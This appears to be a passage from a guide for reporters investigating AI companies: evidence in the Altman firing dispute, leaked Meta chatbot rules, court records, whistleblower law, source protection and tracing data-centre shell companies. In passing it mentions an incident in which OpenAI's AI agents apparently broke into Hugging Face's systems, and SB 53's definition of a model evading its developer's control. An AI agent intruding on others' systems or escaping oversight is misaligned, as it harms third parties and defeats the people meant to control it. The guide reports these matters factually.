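Reporters usually build a timeline in which each entry has a date, a source and, where possible, a document. The order of events can change the meaning of a piece of evidence. Sutskever testified that he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He discussed his concerns with the independent directors, who then asked him to collect supporting screenshots. He therefore assembled the memo to support a conclusion he had already reached. Even if all the screenshots are genuine, a reporter should ask what he left out.

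Witnesses often misremember dates. Sutskever recalled that OpenAI's board and Anthropic discussed a merger just after the firing. He first said the proposal came on Saturday, then said Saturday or Sunday, and he did not know which side had approached the other. Call logs and calendar entries are better evidence of when people spoke and who made contact first.

The deposition also offered a rare test of earlier journalism. OpenAI's lawyer read Sutskever two sentences from a March 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article by Keach Hagey, who had not spoken to him. He confirmed the first, that he had been waiting for the board's dynamics to change. He denied the second, that he had expected employees to cheer the firing, and said he had not expected them to feel strongly either way. Two sentences are a tiny sample, and he was recalling his expectations almost two years later. Still, the sentence he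 denied was about his private expectations, which other people could only have guessed or learned from him.

### How Altman and OpenAI answered

Farrow said that he and Altman spoke more than a dozen times during the final fact-check. Some of Altman's answers changed what the magazine could fairly claim. For example, colleagues recalled him saying he was a champion table-tennis player and then turning out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said he had probably been joking. The colleagues could confirm what he said, but not whether he expected anyone to believe it.

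Critics inside OpenAI made a more serious allegation. They said its leaders had considered selling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any cognitive task a person can, to the highest bidder among governments, and setting the United States, China and Russia against each other. OpenAI replied that this was one of many ideas it had considered for a time. The reply confirms that the idea was discussed, but not how seriously. According to Farrow, some employees took it seriously enough to threaten to resign, and the company never carried it out.

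Altman responded publicly a few days after publication, in a blog post about a petrol-bomb attack on his home. He called the article "incendiary" and suggested that it might have put him in more danger, but he also apologised to people he had hurt. He wrote that he was "not proud of being conflict-averse" and had handled himself badly in the dispute with the old board, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* reports that he later called "incendiary" a bad choice of word. Being conflict-averse is a milder fault than lying, and the admission is compatible with both sides' accounts, because a man who avoids conflict may tell two colleagues what each wants to hear, and one of them may later call it a lie.

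NonZero Newsletter pointed out that much of the article's testimony against Altman was anonymous. The later court testimony covers only some of the episodes. In the passage quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), Farrow and Marantz carefully describe the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The documents prove that senior colleagues made these accusations in writing and that directors received some of them before firing Altman.

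### Two leaks about rules and practice

The Altman investigation was about a person's character, which is hard to document. Leaks about a company's rules and working practices can be easier to confirm, as two cases from 2025 and 2026 illustrate.

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed a bot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, produce false medical information, and help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages about flirting with children, which a spokesman called erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. He acknowledged that Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had raised.

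Within a day, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation and demanded earlier drafts of the rules and the names of those responsible for them. Later that month Meta said it would train its chatbots not to flirt with teenagers or discuss suicide and self-harm with them. In October Hawley and a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

The document was strong evidence about Meta's rules, because the company wrote them and did not dispute the text. It could not show how often a chatbot had talked to a child in this way. To learn that, a reporter would need conversation records or tests with accounts registered to minors.

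In September 2026, Cox reported in 404 Media that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's answers. He had seen instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and several users' prompts, and he quoted a person who worked with them. Together these are stronger evidence than any one document, because a guide alone could describe a project that never started, while the messages and real prompts show people doing the work.

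The contractors do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what a person has used ChatGPT for, in some cases with a hint of where the person lives. OpenAI said that it uses software to remove personal details from conversations, and acknowledged that the software misses some. Anthropic confirmed that it uses human reviewers too. Cox did not quote any of the prompts, to protect his sources. This is sensible, since OpenAI might be able to look up which contractors had opened a particular conversation, but readers have to take his description of the prompts on trust. The evidence also doesn't show what share of all conversations human reviewers read, which is probably what most users would want to know.

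Meta's confirmation is more convincing because it embarrassed the company, whereas a confirmation that makes a company look good needs more checking. Suppose a developer tells a reporter that it cancelled a model because the model failed safety tests. A named executive's word would establish the cancellation, but the reason would be harder to check, because the developer holds the test results and set the standard for passing. The explanation also makes the developer look responsible, so the reporter should ask to see the test reports, and ask whether cost, poor performance or a competitor's plans played a part.

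### Court records

Courts can force companies to hand over documents that sources would be afraid to leak. During discovery, a stage of American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Most of this material stays private at first, often under a protective order that limits who may see it. It becomes public when a party files it with the court without a seal, when a lawyer presents it at trial, or when a judge unseals it, sometimes at the request of a news organisation. Many federal filings are available in free online archives such as CourtListener.

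Court exhibits are usually easier to authenticate than leaks, because the company itself has often handed over the document. American states generally protect fair and accurate reports of court records from defamation claims, even if an allegation in the record is false.

Musk's lawsuit made several internal messages public. In an October 2022 email to the board, Altman proposed releasing a small language model that people could run on their own computers. He wrote, in a passage reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, that this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". This is good evidence of a motive, because Altman wrote it at the time for colleagues. But he also mentioned "extensive discussions" of the subject, so the email may not give all the company's reasons.

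Sworn testimony has limits that may not be apparent from a short quotation. Sutskever answered many questions by saying he did not remember. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI, and his lawyer instructed him not to state its value. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. These ties gave him a reason to go easy on the company, but he also had a reason to defend his criticism of Altman because he had taken part in the firing. A reporter who quotes him should tell readers about both motives.

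The public record of a case is also incomplete. The published text of Sutskever's deposition starts at page 128 and later jumps from page 169 to page 300. The Brockman memo was missing from the documents that Musk's lawyers received. Sutskever's lawyer said this was because they had never asked for it, but Musk's lawyers disagreed. A reporter can't assume that a document doesn't exist just because it is missing from a court file. Quoting from the court's own copy is also safer, since the plain-text version of the deposition that circulates online appears to print at least one of Sutskever's answers under his lawyer's name.

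### The danger of quoting one side

Lawyers choose exhibits that help their case. At the end of Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer objected that Musk's side had shown him documents with passages already highlighted, and Musk's lawyer agreed that the highlighting was not in the originals. Reporters who work from a legal brief also see what lawyers selected, which may be one sentence from a thread of fifty messages.

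Reporters can find companies' internal messages in court filings, such as one unsealed in September 2026 in the news publishers' copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft. In it, the *New York Times*, the *Daily News* and ten other publications quoted internal messages to argue that both companies knew their products threatened journalism. According to Walker (2026), in *OpenAI Execs Hoped to Make “Gazillions” After Feeding Model Journalists’ Work*, the publishers wrote that the defendants "do not dispute" that their chatbots are good at news because they trained on "stolen news content". "Stolen" is the publishers' word, and the case is about whether the copying was unlawful, so the passage should not be read as an admission of theft.

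The most striking quotation, about "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions", also needs to be read in context. The writer was predicting how millions of people would soon see the use of their work. This shows that the writer expected such a reaction and was perhaps uneasy about it, but not that they believed the companies were breaking the law. Walker attributes the words to "executives" in the subheading and to Microsoft in the text. The writer's identity matters because a warning from a senior lawyer would be much stronger evidence of what the company knew than a remark by a junior engineer.

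Other claims in the filing are easier to check. The publishers say that OpenAI used more than 1.8 million *Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, taken from a collection licensed only for non-commercial use. A reporter can read the licence and ask OpenAI whether it used the collection. To check the internal messages, the reporter should look for the full exhibit and the defendants' response, which may quote the sentences that the publishers left out. Some newspapers covering the case are also plaintiffs and should tell their readers so.

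Verdicts can also mislead. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's claims after three weeks of testimony, much of it about whether he and Altman could be trusted. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* notes that both faced criticism, and that OpenAI saw the suit as an attempt to undermine a competitor. The jury found only that Musk had sued after the three-year limit, and did not rule on the substance of his complaint, according to Fortune (2026). A reporter can therefore quote Murati's sworn testimony about Altman, but cannot write that the jury believed her or that it cleared him.

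## What protects an insider who talks to a reporter?

An employee who gives their emails to a reporter has usually broken a promise to the company, unlike one whose emails come out in a court case. In the United States, few laws stop the company from firing or suing that employee. The First Amendment doesn't help against a private employer, because it restricts only the government. Most whistleblower laws protect people who go to a regulator or a manager, but not those who go to the press.

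### What binds insiders

Employee secrecy agreements can contain two separate clauses. A confidentiality clause bars staff from revealing company information, and normally continues after they leave. A non-disparagement clause bars them from criticising the company, even if they rely only on public facts. A former employee bound only by a confidentiality clause can still tell a reporter what they think of the company's management, or explain a published paper.

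Trade-secret law applies even without a signed agreement. Under US federal law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. At an AI developer, this could include a model's design or the number of chips in a training run. The company can sue over a disclosure, and prosecutors can bring charges for deliberate theft. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 makes an exception for people who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The exception doesn't cover people who go to journalists. An internal report on an accident will often contain technical details that are trade secrets, even if the accident itself is not one.

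Insiders also have money at stake. AI developers pay staff partly in shares or similar units, which vest (become the employee's to keep) over several years. Employees who leave normally keep only what has vested. Current staff therefore have more to lose by talking than former staff, unless the company can also take back vested shares.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from ever criticising the company or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, "likely worth millions of dollars", she wrote in a passage that Willison reproduces. A California employment lawyer told Vox that such a threat was "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

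Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not. He admitted that the exit papers included a provision about cancelling equity, but wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the post.

Piper then published company documents that cast doubt on Altman's claim. One, dated 10 April 2023, shows that he signed the incorporation papers for the entity that held employees' equity. Those papers gave the company broad power to take the equity back. Altman approved the papers by signing them, but he may not have read the clause. Fortune (2025) reported that in an April 2025 court declaration, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor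 of OpenAI.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI ever cancelled anyone's vested equity. But the threat alone could keep people quiet, and the ban on mentioning the agreement made it hard for former staff to find out how others had responded.

OpenAI changed its policy less than a week after the first story. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from their non-disparagement clauses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also removed the clause from its standard exit papers. Quartz quotes one exception to the release, for agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. In the memo to former staff, quoted by NBC Los Angeles, the company said it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

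These changes let former staff criticise OpenAI but not reveal its confidential information. The following month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to promise not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. About half the signers withheld their names, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

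### What whistleblower law protects

An insider's legal protection depends heavily on whom they tell. The table compares three laws and one American bill.

| Law | Report to a regulator | Report inside the company | Disclosure to the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Labor Code, including the additions in SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US, mainly fraud at listed companies) | Yes | Yes | No |
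| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes | Yes | On conditions |

California matters most, because several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters there. Its general whistleblower law protects employees who report a suspected violation of law. SB 53, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, extends this protection in two ways, as the Institute for Law & AI explains in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. First, any employee can report a breach of SB 53 itself, such as a large developer's materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, or a failure to report a serious incident. Second, some employees can report a danger even if nobody has broken a law. These "covered employees" are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

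The danger has to be very large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
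- evade the control of its developer or user.

A covered employee can report such a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous disclosures, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and report the disclosures to the board every quarter.

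LawAI's main criticism is that the act covers too few people. Nobody yet knows whether a court would count everyone who works on information security as a covered employee, or only a few members of the safety team. The act leaves out contractors and outside evaluators, although developers rely on both to test their models. It also leaves out cyberattacks that a person directs a model to carry out, however large. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with over $500 million in revenue. Private lawsuits probably deter companies more. An employee can seek damages and a court order, and once they show that their report contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove it would have acted the same way without the report.

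Some federal laws help in narrower cases. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, and Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company listed in November 2026. But in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that the act did not protect two auditors whom Boeing fired for giving information to a Seattle newspaper. Federal labour law protects many employees who talk to the press about their pay or working conditions, but it would rarely cover telling a reporter about a failed safety test.

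Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI-related violations or substantial dangers to public safety, and companies could not remove that protection by contract. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

The European Union's directive of 2019 goes furthest, because it can protect a person who goes public. The insider must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true, and one of these conditions must apply:

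- The insider has already reported to the authorities, and they have not taken appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases.
- The insider has reasonable grounds to see an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- A report to the authorities would carry a risk of retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

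The directive also covers contractors, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. It applies only to breaches of EU law in certain fields, now including breaches of the AI Act, so it may not protect someone who warns of a danger that doesn't involve such a breach. An engineer employed in San Francisco probably can't rely on it.

### What happened to earlier whistleblowers

Evidence on how companies treat whistleblowers comes mainly from industries other than AI. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, with intelligence and energy the most common.

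Of the 30 whistleblowers, at least 17 and perhaps as many as 20 suffered retaliation (57% to 67%), with the record unclear in some cases. Between 43% and 57% damaged their career prospects, and four people received death threats. Only 13% reported anonymously. Half made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and over 80% made their last report to an outsider. These outsiders include regulators as well as journalists, so the figures don't show how many people went to the press.

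Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only famous whistleblowers who succeeded in getting their information out. It leaves out people who stayed silent or were ignored. The 13% figure is probably too low for whistleblowers in general, since a named person makes a better news story. The retaliation figure could be too high, because a dramatic dismissal helps make a case famous, or too low, because an employer may find it easier to punish someone nobody has heard of. None of the cases came from an AI developer, where staff may find a new job more easily than a nuclear engineer could, but may also have far more money tied up in shares.

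### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had parted ways with three employees who had mishandled sensitive information. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had worked on safety. According to *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026), a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the three had given company details to an outside group that tests AI models, including some about how OpenAI's systems are built.

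A week later they published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the three had broken clear policies, but did not describe the information involved. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both accounts. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, another AI company, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

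Later in October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the case. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, were set to delete messages after a chosen time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. People might use the setting to hide a leak or simply to protect their privacy, and it may have deleted the messages that would settle the dispute.

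The dispute was therefore about contact with outside evaluators and safety researchers. The published allegations do not include a claim that the three gave information to a journalist. SB 53 does not list outside evaluators as recipients either, so an employee who told one about a genuine danger might have no protection for doing so. The researchers could still claim that OpenAI was punishing them for raising concerns inside the company, but they would need evidence that those concerns played a part.

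Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly because it found them troublesome. Reporters could investigate this by asking whether other employees kept their jobs after using disappearing messages or sending similar material to evaluators. The House Democrats asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

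### What reporter's privilege covers

Reporter's privilege is a journalist's right to refuse to name a source or hand over unpublished material in legal proceedings. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment does not excuse reporters from testifying before a grand jury, which decides whether to bring criminal charges. Many lower federal courts have since recognised a limited privilege in civil cases. The side that wants a source's name usually has to show that the name is important to the case and that it can't get the name elsewhere. Most states also have shield laws that protect reporters from having to reveal sources, but there is no federal shield law.

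California's shield law is among the strongest. It prevents a court from holding a journalist in contempt for refusing to name a source. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), Apple wanted to know who had leaked details of an unreleased product to two websites. A state appeals court ruled that the people who ran the sites could protect their sources, and that Apple could not get the names from an email provider instead. An AI developer that sued unknown leakers in a California court would face the same obstacle. It might do better bringing a federal trade-secret claim in federal court, where the weaker federal privilege would apply.

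The privilege doesn't always stop investigators from seizing a reporter's equipment. In January 2026 FBI agents searched the home of *Washington Post* reporter Hannah Natanson and took her phone and laptops while investigating a government contractor. Relying on the privilege can also weaken a newsroom's defense against a defamation suit, because the newsroom can't call a secret source to testify that the story was true.

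The most serious gap for insiders is that the privilege doesn't limit their employer's investigation. A company can search work email and check who opened a file, and may identify the source without asking the reporter anything. The privilege doesn't protect the job of a source identified this way.

### How reporters protect sources

The first contact is often the most dangerous, because the source may not have thought about security yet. Newsrooms therefore publish instructions for reaching them on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, or through SecureDrop, a system for sending files to journalists anonymously. Encryption protects messages in transit, but an employer that monitors a device's screen can still read them, so reporters ask sources to avoid work devices and networks. The OpenAI dismissals suggest that a personal phone can also expose a source, because a chat can remain visible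 after its messages have disappeared.

Many reporters tell sources to see a lawyer before handing anything over. A lawyer can read the secrecy agreement and suggest a safer route, such as reporting to a regulator first. The conversation with the lawyer is confidential.

Reporters keep few copies of a sensitive document, encrypt them, and leave the source's name out of their notes. Fewer copies mean less for a thief or a court to find. But a newsroom also needs records of how it checked the story to defend it in court. Reporters have to decide what to delete before any legal demand arrives, because destroying evidence afterwards can be a crime.

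A document can also carry marks that identify its leaker. In 2017 The Intercept gave the US government a copy of a secret National Security Agency report while checking whether it was genuine. Creases in the copy suggested that someone had printed it and carried it out. The agency found that six people had printed the report, and that one of them, Reality Winner, had used her work computer to email The Intercept. A judge later sentenced her to more than five years in prison. Many colour printers also add a pattern of tiny yellow dots that encodes the date and the printer's serial number. Reporters can remove creases and dots by retyping the passages they need, but this doesn't remove differences in wording deliberately added to each copy to trace leaks.

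If only a few people at an AI developer have seen a document, careful handling may not be enough to protect the source, and the reporter should tell the source so before publication. Waiting until more people have seen the document can help. Reporters can also look for the same fact in a court filing, a permit or another public record, which they can cite without mentioning the insider.

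## How can a reporter find out who is behind a data-centre project?

Data centres leave more public records than models do, because the builder needs land, permits and a grid connection. But the records often omit the company that will use the building. Officials in Rosemount, Minnesota, called a planned Meta data centre "Project Bigfoot" for more than a year, and the applicant was Jimnist LLC.

### How companies hide their names

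A code name keeps the company's name out of council agendas and emails. A shell company, which has no business of its own, buys the land and signs the applications. In the United States it is usually a limited liability company (LLC), often registered in Delaware, where the public register doesn't show who owns an LLC. A non-disclosure agreement with the local government bars officials who know the real name from revealing it.

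Kainz (2025), in *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*, reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states for NBC News. In most of them, local officials had signed NDAs and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies. In Virginia, a study led by the sociologist Eric Bonds found NDAs in 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre. Some news reports wrongly give this as 25 of 31 projects, but one county can host many data centres. Bonds thinks the true number is higher because some agreements may not count as public records. In Minnesota, eight of the 12 cities with a known proposal had signed NDAs, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *NDAs, code names and shell companies* (2025).

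The agreements can be broad. In Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, the city's development agency could not reveal even "the existence of the project", according to Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers* (2026). Many of the NDAs NBC obtained require the local government to release as few records as the law allows, and to warn the company first so it can try to prevent the release. Officials don't always know that an NDA covers them. Matt Heinz, an elected supervisor in Pima County, Arizona, said he learned he was under an NDA when a developer's spokesperson accused him of breaking it by talking to a newspaper.

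Companies also ask private landowners for secrecy. In Mason County, Kentucky, a man who would not give his name offered Timothy Grosser $10 million for his farm and asked him to sign an NDA. Grosser would not have learned who the buyer was even if he had signed. Bisnow reports that property developers, which prepare sites and put up the buildings, may have signed NDAs with their future tenants. A developer's representative who refuses to name the tenant at a public meeting may therefore have no choice.

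### Which records to look for

The table lists the main records. Their order varies by project. For example, a city may approve a site plan long before anyone buys the land.

| Record | When it usually appears | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Land parcel record and deed | After the sale | The buyer's legal name and mailing address, sometimes the price |
| Company registration | Before the shell company signs anything | The filing agent, and in some states a manager and an office address |
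| Zoning or site-plan application | Months before construction | The applicant, its engineers, and the size and layout of the site |
| Air permit for backup generators | Before the generators are installed | The number and type of generators, and often a contact |
| Utility and grid filings | Sometimes before any announcement | The power requested, the area and the date, but rarely the customer |
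| Tax-abatement agreement | Around the time of the council's vote | The promised investment and jobs, and who signed |
| Officials' emails | Written from the first contact, released weeks or months after a request | Who met whom, and sometimes the company's real name |
| Contractors' and suppliers' records | Once the builder places orders | Equipment, delivery dates and hints about the customer |

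Reporters often start with the land. County property records usually list the owner and a mailing address, and searching a parcel database such as Regrid for that address can turn up other land with the same owner, according to GIJN's *Techniques for Investigating Data Centers*. But a purchase contract may leave no public record until the sale goes through. In Mason County, 18 landowners had signed contracts that depended on the project going ahead.

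A reporter can look up the owner's name in company registers, or in OpenCorporates, a free database that combines many of them. Delaware's register may show little more than a filing agent. Some other states ask for a manager's name, so it is worth checking every other state where the LLC has registered to do business.

Zoning papers may avoid the words "data centre". Menomonie, Wisconsin, signed a non-disclosure agreement in February 2024, and two months later its council changed a land-use ordinance so that "warehousing" included data centres. More than a year later, the city announced a $1.6 billion proposal. A reporter who reads only the titles of agenda items would miss such a change. Searching for a project's code name online, with results limited to PDF files, can also turn up planning documents.

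Air permits are harder to avoid, because nearly all data centres have backup diesel generators, which often need a state permit. Cleanview sells data on data-centre projects, and its *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes finding 312 pages about OpenAI's Stargate site in a Texas permit database, under the name Longhorn Data Center. Permits also help outsiders estimate how much power a site will use.

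Utility records may include details that a county withholds. Mason County officials rejected records requests from NBC and from a resident, but July 2025 records from the regional power cooperative mention a new customer with a "2.2 gigawatt data center load" due by 2031. The records show the project's scale but don't identify the company behind it.

Reporters looking into tax deals need to read the agreement itself. When Beaver Dam created a special tax district to help fund its project, the agreement mentioned a data centre, but the agenda and minutes did not.

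Emails can show what officials knew and when. In DeForest, Wisconsin, the village president told a meeting in November 2025 that board members had "just learned about this project in the last couple of weeks". Emails obtained by opponents show that the developer had offered the members private meetings about ten weeks earlier, and that village staff had been planning with the company since March. The emails don't prove that she was lying, because the members may not have accepted the offer.

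Records requests can be slow, and the results can be incomplete. A Minnesota state agency took almost four months to release a meeting invitation and a short email that linked Google to a project in Pine Island, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Secrecy surrounds possible plans for gigantic data center in southeastern Minnesota*. In Georgia, WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026) describes an agreement with a water authority in which even the company's name was blacked out. Asking several agencies for the same document can help, because one may release details that another redacted.

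Contractors and suppliers may talk when the company won't. Michelle Ma of Bloomberg told other reporters that her team learned of one deal from a company working on it, and that small partners often want the publicity. Stacie McDonald, who handles communications for data-centre developers, called such projects the "worst kept secret ever" because the construction workers tell the whole town (Saxena, 2026, *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*). But the council has usually voted by the time builders are on site.

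### From "Project Bigfoot" to Meta

The first public clue in Rosemount came in December 2022, when the planning commission approved plans for Project Bigfoot from Jimnist, a Delaware LLC. According to Public Record Media, a non-profit that campaigns for government transparency, the public hearing lasted six minutes and only a consultant for Jimnist spoke. Racket's *What the hell is Project Bigfoot* (2022) repeated a business journal's report of the vote and noted that the University of Minnesota owned the 280-acre site.

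Rosemount had signed an NDA, and its mayor later said the agreement prevented the city from naming Meta. But the university's governing board, the regents, had to approve the land sale, and public boards normally publish papers before they vote. A reporter in December 2022 would therefore have done well to ask which public body still had to approve part of the project.

In September 2023, when the sale came before the regents, FOX 9's *Facebook parent company plans to build $700M data center in Rosemount* used documents about the sale to identify the buyer as Jimnist and the company behind it as Meta. These documents are strong evidence because the seller had every reason to know who was buying. The Minnesota Star Tribune reported that the regents approved the $39.7 million sale that week, with one vote against. By then the city had approved a development plan and rezoned the land without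 telling the public that the project was a data centre.

Requesting the university's emails earlier might not have been enough to identify Meta. Public Record Media later obtained some of them and found that a Meta representative had apparently used a false name, "Ken Confidential". The site is now running, and Epoch AI's *Meta Rosemount* (2026) lists Meta as the owner and user of its chips.

In Beaver Dam, public records only partly helped reporters identify the company behind the project. The development agency signed its NDA with Balloonist LLC in December 2023. In July 2024 the council voted 12–0 for an agreement with a different shell company, Degas LLC, and in November it created the tax district. The city first publicly mentioned a "potential data center project" in February 2025, 14 months after the NDA, and still did not name the company.

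In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that Meta was behind a planned data centre in Wisconsin. The story, republished by Insurance Journal as *Meta Plans Nearly $1 Billion Data Center Project in Wisconsin* (2025), cited state documents showing that a company using an alias had an incentive deal for an $837 million data centre. The documents established that the project existed, but only one person, who was anonymous, identified the company as Meta. Meta declined to comment at the time and confirmed the project that November (Meta, 2025).

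### How Hunterbrook linked Meta to two Ohio projects

The city of Piqua, Ohio, signed an NDA with J5 LLC and approved a tax abatement before residents knew who was behind the company. Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* identified Meta mainly from J5's annual filing in Nevada. The filing lists J5's address as 1601 Willow Road in Menlo Park, California, a building at Meta's headquarters, and its manager as David Kling. A 2021 stock-market filing lists Kling as Facebook's deputy general counsel. The match with a senior Facebook lawyer makes it very unlikely that the address is false. Once reporters know who owns one shell company, they can look for others that resemble it.

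Hunterbrook's other evidence about J5 is weaker. Pamela Gregorski, who works for a company that files corporate papers for clients, signed J5's registrations. Hunterbrook checked all 78 companies that list her as an officer on OpenCorporates and found six with links to data centres. Four were already known to be Meta's, and the others were J5 and Hatchbo LLC. This suggests that Meta may also be behind J5 and Hatchbo, but a filing agent can work for competing companies. Hunterbrook acknowledges that nobody has confirmed a link between Meta and Hatchbo.

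Hunterbrook also connected Meta to DB Stu LLC, which plans a data centre in Mount Orab, Ohio. Gregorski incorporated DB Stu on the same day as Balloonist, the shell company from Beaver Dam. DB Stu's filings name an intermediary that also appears in the papers of other Meta projects, and its NDA is almost identical to J5's. Two unrelated clients of one law firm could have the same NDA template, so the shared intermediary is probably better evidence. The case for DB Stu is good but weaker than the case for J5, where a filing leads directly to Meta's headquarters. Meta did not respond to Hunterbrook. The article says that J5 "appears to be" a front for Meta, which fits the evidence better than its headline does.

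The publisher's affiliated investment fund, Hunterbrook Capital, could profit if a story moves a share price. The article states that the fund held no related positions at publication, but that this could change. The article may affect the share price of the equipment supplier Solaris most, since it discusses the company's 500 MW rental deal with Hatchbo and heavy dependence on xAI. Readers can check the identification of J5 against the Nevada filing without having to trust the publisher.

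### Access depends on the place

Texas counties generally have no zoning powers, so a data centre outside city limits may not need a zoning application. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, treats figures for individual projects as private and publishes mostly totals. According to the Texas Tribune, data centres had asked to connect 466,497 MW as of June, more than five times the most power the grid has ever supplied. Developers will probably never build much of this, so a grid request is weak evidence that a project will go ahead.

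Other Texas records are easier to get. The state comptroller publishes all local tax-abatement agreements but does not sort them by industry, so a reporter may need the shell company's name to find one. Large construction projects must also register with the state licensing department, whose database can show the owner, location and estimated cost. Kentucky is stricter at the early stage. Its records law exempts documents about where a business might locate if nobody has yet disclosed its interest, which is why the requests in Mason County failed.

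Brazil publishes some information that American reporters would often have to request. The Pulitzer Center's *How We're Investigating Brazil’s Data Center Development Boom* (2025) explains how a team at Intercept Brasil used it. The reporters sent separate information requests to several ministries, and the energy ministry released a list of the companies that had asked to connect data centres to the main grid. For a site in Eldorado do Sul, they paid a notary's office for a copy of the land registration, which gave the exact location, dimensions and price.

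Another site, in Caucaia, was officially a project of the wind-power company Casa dos Ventos. The reporters doubted that a wind company would run a data centre of that size. More than two federal sources told them that TikTok and its parent, ByteDance, were involved. The reporters also checked government websites that list officials' meetings and found at least five between senior officials and TikTok staff with job titles such as "infrastructure lead". The state governor attended all of them. These records corroborate the sources well because the government logged the meetings independently. Reuters published a similar finding a few days earlier, but it may have spoken to some of the same people.

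### Why companies and officials want secrecy

A landowner who knows that the buyer is one of the world's richest companies is likely to ask for a higher price. Companies also don't want competitors to learn where they are building and how fast. Tricia Braun, who leads Wisconsin's data-centre trade group, says this applies to any industry making large investments. Many early plans are also never built, and publishing every one could alarm residents needlessly.

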